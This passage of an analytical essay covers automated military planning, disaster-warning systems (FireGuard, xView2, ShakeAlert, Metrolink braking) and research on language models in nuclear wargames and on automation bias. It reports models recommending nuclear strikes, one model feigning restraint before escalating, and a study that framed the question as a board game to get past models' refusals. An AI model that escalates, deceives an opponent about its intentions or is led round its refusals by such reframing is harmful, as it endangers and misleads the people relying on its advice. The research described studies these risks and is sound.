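Reed fears that an adversary will deliberately corrupt the data. In September 2026 he warned of "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence", and listed scarce data and flawed synthetic data among the command's own problems. A false report that a port had closed might be more useful to an enemy than bombing it, because software could divert every ship before anyone checked. Requiring a second source before a large diversion would take a little time but prevent most of the damage.

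Human approval may not catch these errors. DART's designers wanted planners to be able to edit a 7,000-record schedule within six hours, or about three seconds per record. Defense secretaries have never read such schedules line by line, and have relied instead on officers who built them and could explain choices such as sending the fuel trucks before the tanks.

If an agent builds the schedule, those officers may know little more about it than he does. They can ask the agent to explain the schedule, and a current language model will usually do so clearly, but a clear explanation doesn't prove that the fuel exists. The danger grows after a long run of good plans, because automation bias makes officers less likely to check.

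A useful approval procedure would show leaders what they are choosing. For the brigade, it might list the first step that Russia can see, the last day the brigade can easily turn back, and the two or three assumptions that would make the plan fail if they were wrong. It should also include a serious option to do less, because a commander choosing among 300 ways to send troops may never consider waiting.

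### The timetables of 1914

People who worry about automated mobilisation often compare it with July and August 1914. The British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that railway schedules helped drag Europe into the First World War. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could finish mobilising, so once Russia began, every day of negotiation seemed to make the German plan less likely to work.

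In the best-known example, on 1 August, Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly thought Britain would keep France out of the war and asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. A small German unit entered Luxembourg before an order to halt could reach it.

Later historians have objected that this blames the timetables too much. Marc Trachtenberg argued that political leaders in 1914 understood that mobilisation was likely to mean war, and ordered it anyway. The tsar cancelled Russia's general mobilisation on the evening of 29 July and ordered it again the next day, after his ministers argued with him. Fritz Fischer blamed German leaders who were willing to risk a European war to increase their country's power. Even Moltke's claim was doubtful, since a former head of the army's railway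 division later wrote a book to show that he could have moved much of the army east.

The objections are convincing about who was responsible, but rigid plans may still have removed options just when leaders wanted them. Planning software would have helped with this. A modern version of DART could have tested an eastern deployment within hours, and Moltke would have needed another reason to refuse one. Russia also lacked a workable plan for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone, and its generals said a partial mobilisation would disrupt a later general one. Planners could have used software to look for a partial plan that kept general mobilisation possible.

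Scale AI uses a similar argument today. The company says that American plans take two years to write and are often obsolete by the time they are printed, and that a war with China might not leave its customers two days to plan. More flexible plans would be an improvement. But faster planning would not have removed Germany's reason to strike before Russia was ready, and might have strengthened it if Russia had been able to mobilise in half the time.

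The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, apparently learned only on 31 July 1914 that the army's plan included a surprise attack on the Belgian city of Liège within days of mobilisation. He had been trying to manage the diplomacy without knowing how little time the plan left for it. A president who reads a one-page summary of a 7,000-record schedule could make the same mistake if the AI agent that wrote the summary treated a similar early attack as a minor detail.

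## Wildfires, earthquakes and disaster relief

Disaster agencies can automate their warnings without worrying about an adversary's response, whereas a military that sends a brigade to deter an attack can provoke one. These agencies also deal with fires and earthquakes often enough to find out whether their software works. Three American systems cover different stages of a disaster: FireGuard finds wildfires, ShakeAlert warns of earthquakes seconds before the shaking arrives, and xView2 maps damaged buildings afterwards.

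### Finding fires with military satellites

Infrared satellites that can detect a rocket's exhaust can also detect wildfires. FireGuard, a National Guard programme, combines data from military and civilian satellites with images from drones and ground cameras. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite images of wildfires are saving lives* (2021), officials alter the images before sharing them to hide what the classified sensors can do.

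Two teams of intelligence analysts, in California and Colorado, do most of the interpretation. The National Guard says they use Firefly, an algorithm from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the Pentagon. It is unclear from public accounts whether Firefly uses machine learning. The analysts judge whether a hot spot is a campfire, a burning car or a fire that could spread, and in California they alert one of two regional fire centres, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They also outline the burning area and update the outline as often as every 15 minutes. FireGuard supports fire commanders, who decide where to send crews.

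A newer civilian system, run by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), is faster at sending the first alert. It uses AI to search weather-satellite data for fires, and its programme manager says alerts can go out one minute after a fire's energy reaches the satellite. Unofficial Networks' *Next Generation Fire System (NGFS)* (2025) reports that Oklahoma officials credited the satellites with the first detection of 19 fires in one outbreak. FireGuard's 15-minute figure is the time between map updates, so comparing it with NOAA's one minute doesn't show how much faster NOAA's system is. A fire front moving at 4 kilometres an hour advances a kilometre between FireGuard updates, so crews cannot rely on the map alone to stay safe.

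There seems to be no public count of FireGuard's false alerts or missed fires, so it is hard to say how often it is wrong. Esri, which sells mapping software, counts more than 127,000 maps and analyses covering 8,872 American fires since 2019, but those figures measure output, not accuracy. The Guard could count the errors by comparing its alerts with fire departments' records. The comparison should separate remote fires from suburban ones, because the Guard says FireGuard is best at finding fires in remote places and at odd hours, when nobody is around to call the fire department.

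A false alert usually leads to an unnecessary phone call or trip. On a day with dozens of fires, it could do more harm, because an engine sent to a campfire can't go to a burning house.

### Mapping damaged buildings

After a disaster, analysts traditionally compare satellite pictures by hand to find damaged buildings, which can take weeks, according to IBM's *The xView2 AI Challenge*. The Defense Innovation Unit ran the xView2 competition to find software that could do it in hours. The training data came from *Creating xBD* (Gupta, Goodman and colleagues, 2019), by a team from the Pentagon, Carnegie Mellon University and a private company.

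The dataset, xBD, has 850,736 building annotations from 19 disasters between 2011 and 2019, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). It pairs pictures taken before and after each disaster. Annotators outlined the buildings on the earlier picture and gave each building a damage level. xView2 relies mainly on a neural network that learns from these examples to find buildings and assign damage levels itself.

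| Level | Structural signs | Flood signs |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | No structural damage or burn marks | No water |
| Minor | Partly burnt, roof elements missing, or visible cracks | Water surrounding the building |
| Major | Part of a wall or roof has collapsed | Surrounded by water or mud |
| Destroyed | Completely collapsed or gone | Partly or completely covered by water or mud |

Two of the flood definitions are almost the same, so a building with water around it could be labelled as either minor or major damage. More computing power cannot determine which label an annotator would have picked. Most cracks are also far too narrow to see, because each pixel covers 30 to 80 centimetres of ground. At that resolution, a house 10 metres wide is only about 12 to 33 pixels across.

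Models trained on xBD therefore tend to do best on undamaged and destroyed buildings and worst on minor damage. An ordinary average can obscure this weakness. If a model scores 0.9 out of 1 on three levels and 0.3 on minor damage, its ordinary average is 0.75. The competition used a harmonic mean, which is more sensitive to a single low score and gives 0.6 in this example.

*Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) examines models that judge a building by its surroundings, which can produce a correct label without detecting damage to the building itself. Surroundings are part of how flood damage is defined, but an earthquake can collapse one apartment block and leave the next standing. A model that relies on the neighbourhood may still find the worst-hit districts but be unreliable for individual buildings.

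Risk and Resilience Hub, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that xView2 supported several search-and-rescue teams after the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey and helped identify damage nobody had reported. It had already been used after wildfires and floods. These reports show that people used xView2's maps, but not how often the maps were right or whether they led to rescues. Images taken from above can also miss earthquake damage, because a building can lose its ground floor and keep its roof.

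### Seconds before the shaking

An earthquake sends out two main kinds of waves. P-waves travel through rock at about 6 kilometres a second and rarely cause damage. The more destructive S-waves travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington, detects the P-waves near the earthquake and sends an electronic warning that can arrive before the S-waves.

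*ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system produces earthquake alerts. Once four or more stations detect P-waves, an algorithm called EPIC estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude. Where stations are close together, the first alert usually goes out 4 to 6 seconds after the earthquake begins. A second algorithm uses the pattern of strong shaking to estimate how much of the fault is breaking, and in very large earthquakes a third uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has moved. Other software predicts the shaking in each area and issues an alert if the predicted shaking exceeds a set level.

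These are conventional algorithms, based on seismologists' formulas for how waves spread and weaken. ShakeAlert is fast mainly because it has about 1,400 seismic stations, many of them close to faults, and a neural network could not detect a wave before it reached a sensor either.

The table assumes that detection takes 5 seconds and delivery 3, and ignores the earthquake's depth.

| Distance from the epicentre | S-waves arrive after | Warning | Warning if a person took 10 seconds to approve it |
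|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 6 seconds | None | None |
| 60 km | 17 seconds | 9 seconds | None |
| 100 km | 29 seconds | 21 seconds | 11 seconds |

Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, conclude that nobody has time to approve an earthquake alert. Waiting for approval would eliminate the warning time 60 kilometres from the epicentre and halve it at 100 kilometres. People nearest the epicentre, where shaking is usually strongest, get no warning with or without human approval.

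The first estimate can also be badly wrong, because the fault may still be breaking. In December 2024 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino in northern California. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) found that the system took 15 seconds to produce its first estimate, a magnitude of 5.6. The delay was long because the earthquake was offshore, with few sensors nearby. Phones still received about five million alerts, and the longest warnings before potentially damaging shaking ranged from 5 to 55 seconds.

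Engineers have made ShakeAlert wait five seconds after an alert before warning places more than 100 kilometres from the epicentre, where people have time to wait for a better estimate. It warns closer places immediately because people there need the warning sooner. In May 2023 an earthquake near Prattville, California, was first estimated at magnitude 6.4, but five seconds later the estimate had fallen to 5.5. The wait prevented an unnecessary emergency alert in Sacramento.

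### Trains and valves that act by themselves

Some equipment responds to ShakeAlert automatically. The city of Grants Pass, Oregon, uses it to close valves at its reservoirs, according to WaterISAC's *The Benefits of USGS’s Earthquake Early Warning System for Critical Infrastructure*. A broken pipe could otherwise drain water the city needs for drinking and fighting fires, while closing a valve by mistake does little harm if someone soon reopens it.

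In September 2021 Metrolink, a commuter railway in southern California, began sending earthquake messages to drivers on one line, and they had to brake by hand. By May 2022 trains on that line were braking automatically, because Metrolink wanted to avoid human error and slow reactions, according to a ShakeAlert case study (2022). A train at 50 miles an hour covers 112 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to read a message and respond. In April 2025 the automatic system stopped three trains after a magnitude 5.2 earthquake near San Diego, according to Mass Transit's *Metrolink to deploy Earthquake Early Warning System during worldwide earthquake drill*.

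This delegates the decision to an automated system, and a person watching would have little chance to intervene. People still choose in advance how much shaking should stop a train, and they decide when it can run normally again. On BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail network, trains slow automatically to about 27 miles an hour, and staff inspect the track before normal service resumes.

*A Framework for Evaluating Earthquake Early Warning for an Infrastructure Network* (2021) simulated 1,000 years of earthquakes around BART's tracks. It measured shaking in gals. Shaking of 120 gal, about 12% of the acceleration of gravity, is enough to damage track. The results assume perfect forecasts and no delays in the data.

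| Trains brake if forecast shaking exceeds | Stops per year | Share of stops with damaging shaking | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gal | 3.5 | About 6% | 11.7 seconds |
| 40 gal | About 1 | 22% | 8.4 seconds |
| 120 gal | About 0.2 | 100% | 7.1 seconds |

None of these warnings lasts long enough to stop a train travelling at 50 miles an hour, because stopping takes about 17 seconds and 186 metres. They still help because a train that brakes early crosses less damaged track. At the 10-gal setting, a train in an area about to have damaging shaking gets an average of 7.5 seconds of warning. It slows to 27.5 miles an hour before the shaking arrives and then needs only 56 more metres to stop, so it crosses 130 fewer metres of damaged track.

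In the study's example, the expected loss from crossing a mile of damaged track is $800,000, and an unnecessary stop costs $1,000. Avoiding 130 metres of damaged track is therefore worth about $65,000. By the rule from the first section, with F at $1,000 and L at $65,000, the train should brake if the chance of damage is above about 1.5%. Even at the most sensitive setting, 6% of stops are justified, which is well above that threshold.

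But $1,000 is a very low estimate of the cost of stopping a city's trains. Hoodline's *East Bay Quake Jolts Commute as BART Slows Systemwide* (2026) reports that BART warned passengers of delays of up to 20 minutes after a small earthquake in February 2026. If 10,000 passengers each lose 20 minutes, and their time is worth $20 an hour, the stop costs about $67,000. The threshold then rises to 51%, which neither the 10-gal nor the 40-gal setting meets. The example's derailment cost of $1.6 million is also low if passengers die. If a derailment costs $160 million, the threshold falls back to about 1%.

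The case for automatic braking therefore depends on valuing passengers' lives far above their lost time, which most railways and passengers presumably do. For nuclear power stations, however, Minson and colleagues cite a cost of more than $250 million for an emergency reactor shutdown, and suggest that early warning may not justify one.

### The earthquake that did not happen

On the morning of 4 December 2025, phones across northern California received a false alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the alert to five seismic stations. Faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres produced false readings from three of the stations. The seismometer at a fourth was malfunctioning, and the fifth, in a built-up area, had picked up local noise.

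EPIC's four-station requirement is supposed to prevent this, but one communications fault produced three of the readings, so only one more error was needed to meet it. As with NORAD's matching false warnings in 1979, the sources were not independent.

ShakeAlert had other safeguards against such signals, but USGS says they were insufficient. Staff monitor the system around the clock but checked the data only after the alert had gone out, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*. They cancelled the alert quickly, which limited the harm to a fright and some lost trust, but a mistaken missile launch could not be undone.

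The following March, the USGS detection system reported several more earthquakes that had not happened. SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) gives their magnitudes as 3.2 to 3.8, too small to set off alarms on phones.

The causes in December were mostly worn or faulty equipment, which costs money to maintain. According to KFI AM 640's *California Earthquake Alert System Faces Funding Cuts* (2026), the proposed federal budget for 2027 would cut ShakeAlert's funding by $25.2 million, a House bill would preserve it, and Congress had not decided by late November 2026.

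### Learning from frequent failures

The Nevada alert stood out because ShakeAlert has a long record to compare it with. Marty, in *CEEWS*, counts 106 correct alerts in California between October 2019 and August 2024, three false ones and eight missed earthquakes. Even the three false alerts came from real earthquakes that the system had put in the wrong place. So 97% of alerts were correct, and the system caught 93% of the earthquakes it should have. (The Congressional Research Service counts 12 misses over a slightly shorter period, partly because it includes earthquakes whose magnitude the system underestimated.)

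Eight misses in 114 earthquakes are enough to estimate that the true miss rate is probably between 4% and 13%, if future earthquakes resemble these. A nuclear warning system has no attacks in its record, so its miss rate cannbe estimated this way. Its operators can count false alarms and test the sensors on missile trials, but they cannot check how the whole system performs in an attack.

Real earthquakes also expose design errors in warning systems. When a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck Ridgecrest, California, in July 2019, no station that recorded very strong shaking could have received a useful warning. McGuire and colleagues explain that data arrived late, and that the software relied so heavily on the first few seconds of P-waves that its estimate could not have reached 7.1 even if the data had been on time. Engineers rewrote the algorithms, tested them on recordings of past earthquakes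 and began using the new version in March 2024.

Large earthquakes are rare. Each one-point increase in magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times less common, so a period with 106 earthquakes above magnitude 4.5 should have about one above 6.5 and about a one-in-ten chance of one above 7.5. ShakeAlert's engineers supplement the limited data on large earthquakes with Japanese recordings and simulated earthquakes.

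Earthquake warning systems are also easier to test because earthquakes do not adapt to them, whereas an adversary who learns how a warning system works can try to deceive it. Damage-mapping software is harder to test than earthquake warning but easier than attack warning, because disasters are frequent but a flood in Pakistan looks different from a hurricane in Florida. *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) therefore tests models on datasets they were not trained on, which gives better evidence of how they will perform in the next disaster.

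### When the response is the slow step

ShakeAlert can detect an earthquake in five seconds, but the Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* found that alerts sent through the government's emergency phone system often arrived after the shaking had started. In a 2019 test, delivery took between 4 seconds and tens of seconds. People then need another 5 to 15 seconds to get under a table. Detecting the earthquake a second sooner makes almost no difference when a phone takes 20 seconds to receive the alert.

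Evacuation can take far longer than detection. On 8 November 2018 people reported the Camp Fire in northern California within minutes of a power line starting it. The fire reached the town of Paradise about an hour and a half later. Traffic blocked the few roads out, and 85 people died. A satellite could hardly have detected the fire much sooner, but better communication might have saved some lives, because many residents never received an evacuation alert.

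Suppose a town has 10,000 cars, its roads can carry 2,500 an hour and a fire will arrive in 90 minutes. A full evacuation would take four hours, so even if everyone sets out immediately, only 3,750 cars escape before the fire arrives. Detecting the fire ten minutes earlier would let about 400 more escape. Opening the inbound lanes to outbound traffic might double the roads' capacity, which would let 3,750 more escape in the same 90 minutes and cut the full evacuation to two hours.

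Rescue after an earthquake is similarly limited by when satellites pass overhead. In 2023, Robinson, Fobi and Ortiz, in *Damage Assessment Following the 2023 Earthquake in Turkey*, used Microsoft's AI, separately from xView2, to estimate from satellite pictures taken over the first three days that 3,849 buildings in four cities were damaged or destroyed. Analysing each picture in a minute instead of an hour would not have made the pictures available any sooner.

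Many survivors already knew where their neighbours were trapped and were waiting for cranes and trained crews. If 1,000 buildings need searching and each of 100 crews takes a day per building, the search lasts ten days, and few people trapped under rubble survive that long. A map can help crews find a collapsed block that nobody has reported, but producing it six hours sooner does not increase the number of cranes.

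## Language models and human operators in simulated crises

Nuclear crises are too rare to test language models on, so researchers use wargames, in which players act as governments or commanders in an invented conflict. In 2023, the Pentagon was already testing five language models on military planning. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who had planned VanHerck's first experiments, helped with the tests and said the military could deploy a language model "in the very near term".

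### Eight nations, fourteen days

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran simulations in which a single model played all eight nations. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. On each of 14 simulated days, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident, and each model played each of these three scenarios ten times.

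The researchers gave every action a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for no change, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. They added up each nation's scores for the day and averaged the totals across the eight nations. In the version with no incident, GPT-3.5's average rose from about 10 to 26. No model's score fell significantly in any version, and all five models kept building up their nations' armed forces. Nuclear strikes made up about 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions, at most about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's, and none of GPT-4's and Claude 2's.

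The score can be misleading because it adds up small provocations. In simulations with no opening incident, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 without taking any violent action, while Llama 2 averaged 4.4 despite launching about four nuclear strikes across its ten simulations. GPT-4 scored higher mainly because it took about three times as many actions.

Rivera's team had no human players. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national-security experts for *Human vs. Machine* and had them work in 48 teams to advise an American president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game, 80 times for each setting. The game had 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models' choices were less like the experts'.

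The models in this study were more aggressive than the experts in some respects and less in others, though other papers sometimes cite it as showing that models are more aggressive. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let a new AI weapon select targets.

The models were worst at imitating disagreement. Describing the players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their choices, and Lamparth and colleagues say the simulated debates had a "farcical harmony". A commander who asked one of these models to play a whole staff would have heard only one opinion.

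### Payne's nuclear tournament

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested much stronger models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns. A turn worked like this:

1. Each model assessed the crisis and its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
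3. It announced what it intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could be different.
4. The game revealed both actions at once and shifted territory towards the side that had escalated further.

The models chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw only a description of each option, but Payne also gave each one a number. A tactical nuclear strike on a military target was 450, a threat to destroy major cities was 850, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. Once a model reached the nuclear options, there was a 5% to 15% chance each turn that an accident would replace its choice with a more extreme one.

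| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | Games in which it reached threats to cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% |

(The wins leave out games in which a model played itself.)

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear threats and strikes, and after only 18% of those at the level of tactical use or above.

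GPT-5.2 seemed to escalate much further when it faced a deadline. Its median peak escalation score was 900 with a deadline and 175 without one, where 175 means moving nuclear weapons forward. In one game, it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then ordered tactical nuclear strikes at the last moment. Gemini, its opponent, had just written that GPT-5.2 tended not to carry out its threats. Tests using only open-ended crises would have made GPT-5.2 look very cautious.

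The deadlines came with different stories, though, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate their effects. In one deadline scenario, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". In another, losing meant the end of the nation's independence. But a third was about mining rights, and GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in both of its games there, so the threat of destruction cannot be the whole explanation.

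The rules also rewarded escalation. A side that made a concession while its opponent pressed on lost territory automatically and could not regain any of it through goodwill. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but the scoring makes it less so, because a sensible human player would soon have learned to avoid concessions too.

### Asking in Japanese

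*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reduced the crisis to a single move. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons, after earlier rounds that Touchent had scripted. Launching a nuclear strike guaranteed victory with no retaliation, and the prompt did not mention civilians. Each model answered 30 times for each combination of scenario and language.

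In one scenario the country was already certain to win, so it did not need to strike. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 still launched in every English run, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of English runs, 13% of Japanese runs, and every French and Portuguese run.

Touchent suggests that reasoning in Japanese brings up associations with the victims of nuclear weapons. To test this, Touchent told Sonnet to think entirely in a particular language. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to think in English and 37% when told to think in Japanese. With no instruction about language, it had launched in 40% of runs, close to the Japanese result. Surprisingly, telling it to think in English more than doubled the launch rate, even though the prompt was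 already in English.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) tested eight models' recommendations in 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, which builds Thunderforge. About half of the scenarios were crises in which the model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The rest concerned arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

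The researchers varied which country the model was advising. In some versions of the crises, they added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike. They asked every question five times, shuffling the options, and collected about 380,000 answers.

The main measure for the crises was the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. It ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Two of the five options were nuclear, so picking at random would have produced 40%. Almost all of the models' nuclear recommendations were for threats. No model recommended nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

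The country a model advised affected the nuclear share more than the added sentences did. Averaged over all the models, the share was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be accurate, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The added sentences raised the share by up to 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models.

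The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42%. An officer who asked once would see one reasoned answer, with no sign that the next run might contradict it. But the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often.

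A model's advice in a crisis was a poor predictor of its advice on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in the crises, but it advised against arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, with very different results.

| Experiment | What a nuclear strike gained | How often GPT-5.2 chose one |
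|---|---|---|
| Touchent's board game, in English | Certain victory | 100% of answers |
| Payne's tournament | Territory, with a risk of retaliation | At least once in 64% of games |
| Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark | No points or prize | Under 2% of crisis answers |

Part of the difference arises because a small chance of a strike on each turn adds up over a game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance per turn would produce at least one strike in 28% of games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). The rest probably comes from differences in the rules and scenarios. None of these figures measures GPT-5.2's general willingness to use nuclear weapons.

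### Are the models just playing a game?

One objection to these experiments is that a model given a war game may write what usually happens in war games and thrillers. Some evidence supports this. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Payne told the models that one of the leaders was "unpredictable" and "dramatic". When Gemini played that leader and described its unpredictability as a tool, it was partly following that description.

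Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. This shows that the models differ, but they could differ and still be playing a role. He adds that imitation of the Cold War should have produced careful crisis management, since no Cold War crisis ended in nuclear use. But much Cold War writing, including the strategists' own books, was about fighting a nuclear war, and the models could also have imitated that.

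Real planning requests look a lot like war games. They name two sides, list their forces and ask for courses of action. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of US European Command feeding a model data on Russian troop movements and asking for ways to deter Russia. If a model responds to such a request as though it were a war game, staff planning for real troops will get advice suited to a game.

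Critics can also object that the scenarios push models towards escalation, which is largely true of Payne's and Touchent's experiments. The benchmark supports this objection, since models almost never recommended nuclear use when nothing rewarded it. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) makes the related criticism that most such research uses open-ended invented worlds, whereas real training exercises give players fixed roles and a limited set of actions. But governments in a crisis do face deadlines and want to win, so a model that is restrained only when the question is neutral could fail when its advice matters most.

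The simulations matter even if language models never get launch authority, because similar models now draft options for military staffs, through Thunderforge and other programs, and those drafts can influence decisions. Payne says nobody wants to give the models launch authority. That seems to be true of language models, although Lowther and McGiffin did propose letting an AI system order retaliation.

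Suppose a staff asks a model for three separate plans, and each has a 20% chance of including a nuclear threat, roughly DeepSeek's rate in the benchmark. The chance that at least one plan includes a threat is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The leader can reject the threat, but it is now among his options. Jensen and colleagues worry that software that offers nuclear threats so readily could help normalize them. They also caution that a system set up for a particular headquarters, with its own instructions and documents, may behave differently from the public models they tested.

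### Friend or enemy in seven seconds

The harm a bad draft does depends on who reads it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

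People with a little background in AI were more willing to follow its advice, changing their answers 25% of the time after receiving it, compared with about 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

However, changing an answer can be a reasonable response to advice rather than a sign of automation bias. The participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

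The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of time pressure. People changed their answers three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both cut the time to seven seconds and hid more of the aircraft, so either change could have caused the increase.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the aircraft could settle the question. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for other differences. (The paper also gives figures of 3.9% and 9%, but these are shares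 of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right.)

The cadets scored 77% in practice, compared with 52% for the public, but the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Training is a plausible explanation. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public changed theirs about equally often either way. But the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and ordinary experience with chatbots could account for part of the difference. The cadets were also students answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, so the result may not apply to a tired officer on duty.

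Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This is probably an overestimate, because their total of 516 cadet rounds seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had no reason to change anything. The total is almost the same as the number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519).

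Rejecting good advice can still be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode the computer.

### When a human check catches errors

An operator who overrules an accurate AI can increase errors. Suppose an AI identifies 95% of aircraft correctly and an operator looking at the same pictures identifies 77% correctly, as the cadets did in practice. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about 26% of the time, and the AI will be right in 85% of those cases. An operator who always overrules the AI when they disagree raises the error rate from 5% to 23%.

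The operator becomes useful when he has evidence the AI lacks. Suppose he can telephone an air-traffic controller, and the calls reveal 80% of the AI's errors but lead him to overrule it wrongly in 1% of the cases where it is right. Over 1,000 aircraft, the AI makes 50 errors. The calls correct 40 of them and add about ten, leaving about 20. The operator doesn't need to be better than the AI at recognising aircraft, as long as he has a telephone and enough time to call.

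In the experiments' harder rounds, one identifying feature was completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice by looking. Kahn and colleagues therefore left those rounds out of their measure of automation bias. An operator on duty would still have had to approve or reject the identification without being able to check it, so his approval would have been only a formality.

Saving staff can have the same effect. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an American Army corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. If the output is similar, each person is now responsible for about 100 times as much of it. That is fine if the staff no longer needed were mostly copying data between systems, but some of them may also have caught mistakes.

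Commanders can also remove the human check by order. If procedures tell operators to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, as the Patriot crews' training did in 2003, whoever wrote the procedures is responsible for the failure. Good software makes this excess trust harder to notice. A research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people missed more errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

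The experiments probably made checking easier than it is in practice, because every participant answered before seeing the advice. A Patriot operator sees the computer's symbol first, and a staff officer who asks a model for plans usually starts by reading them. Headquarters could copy the experiments by having officers write down their own assessment and two or three options before they see the software's.

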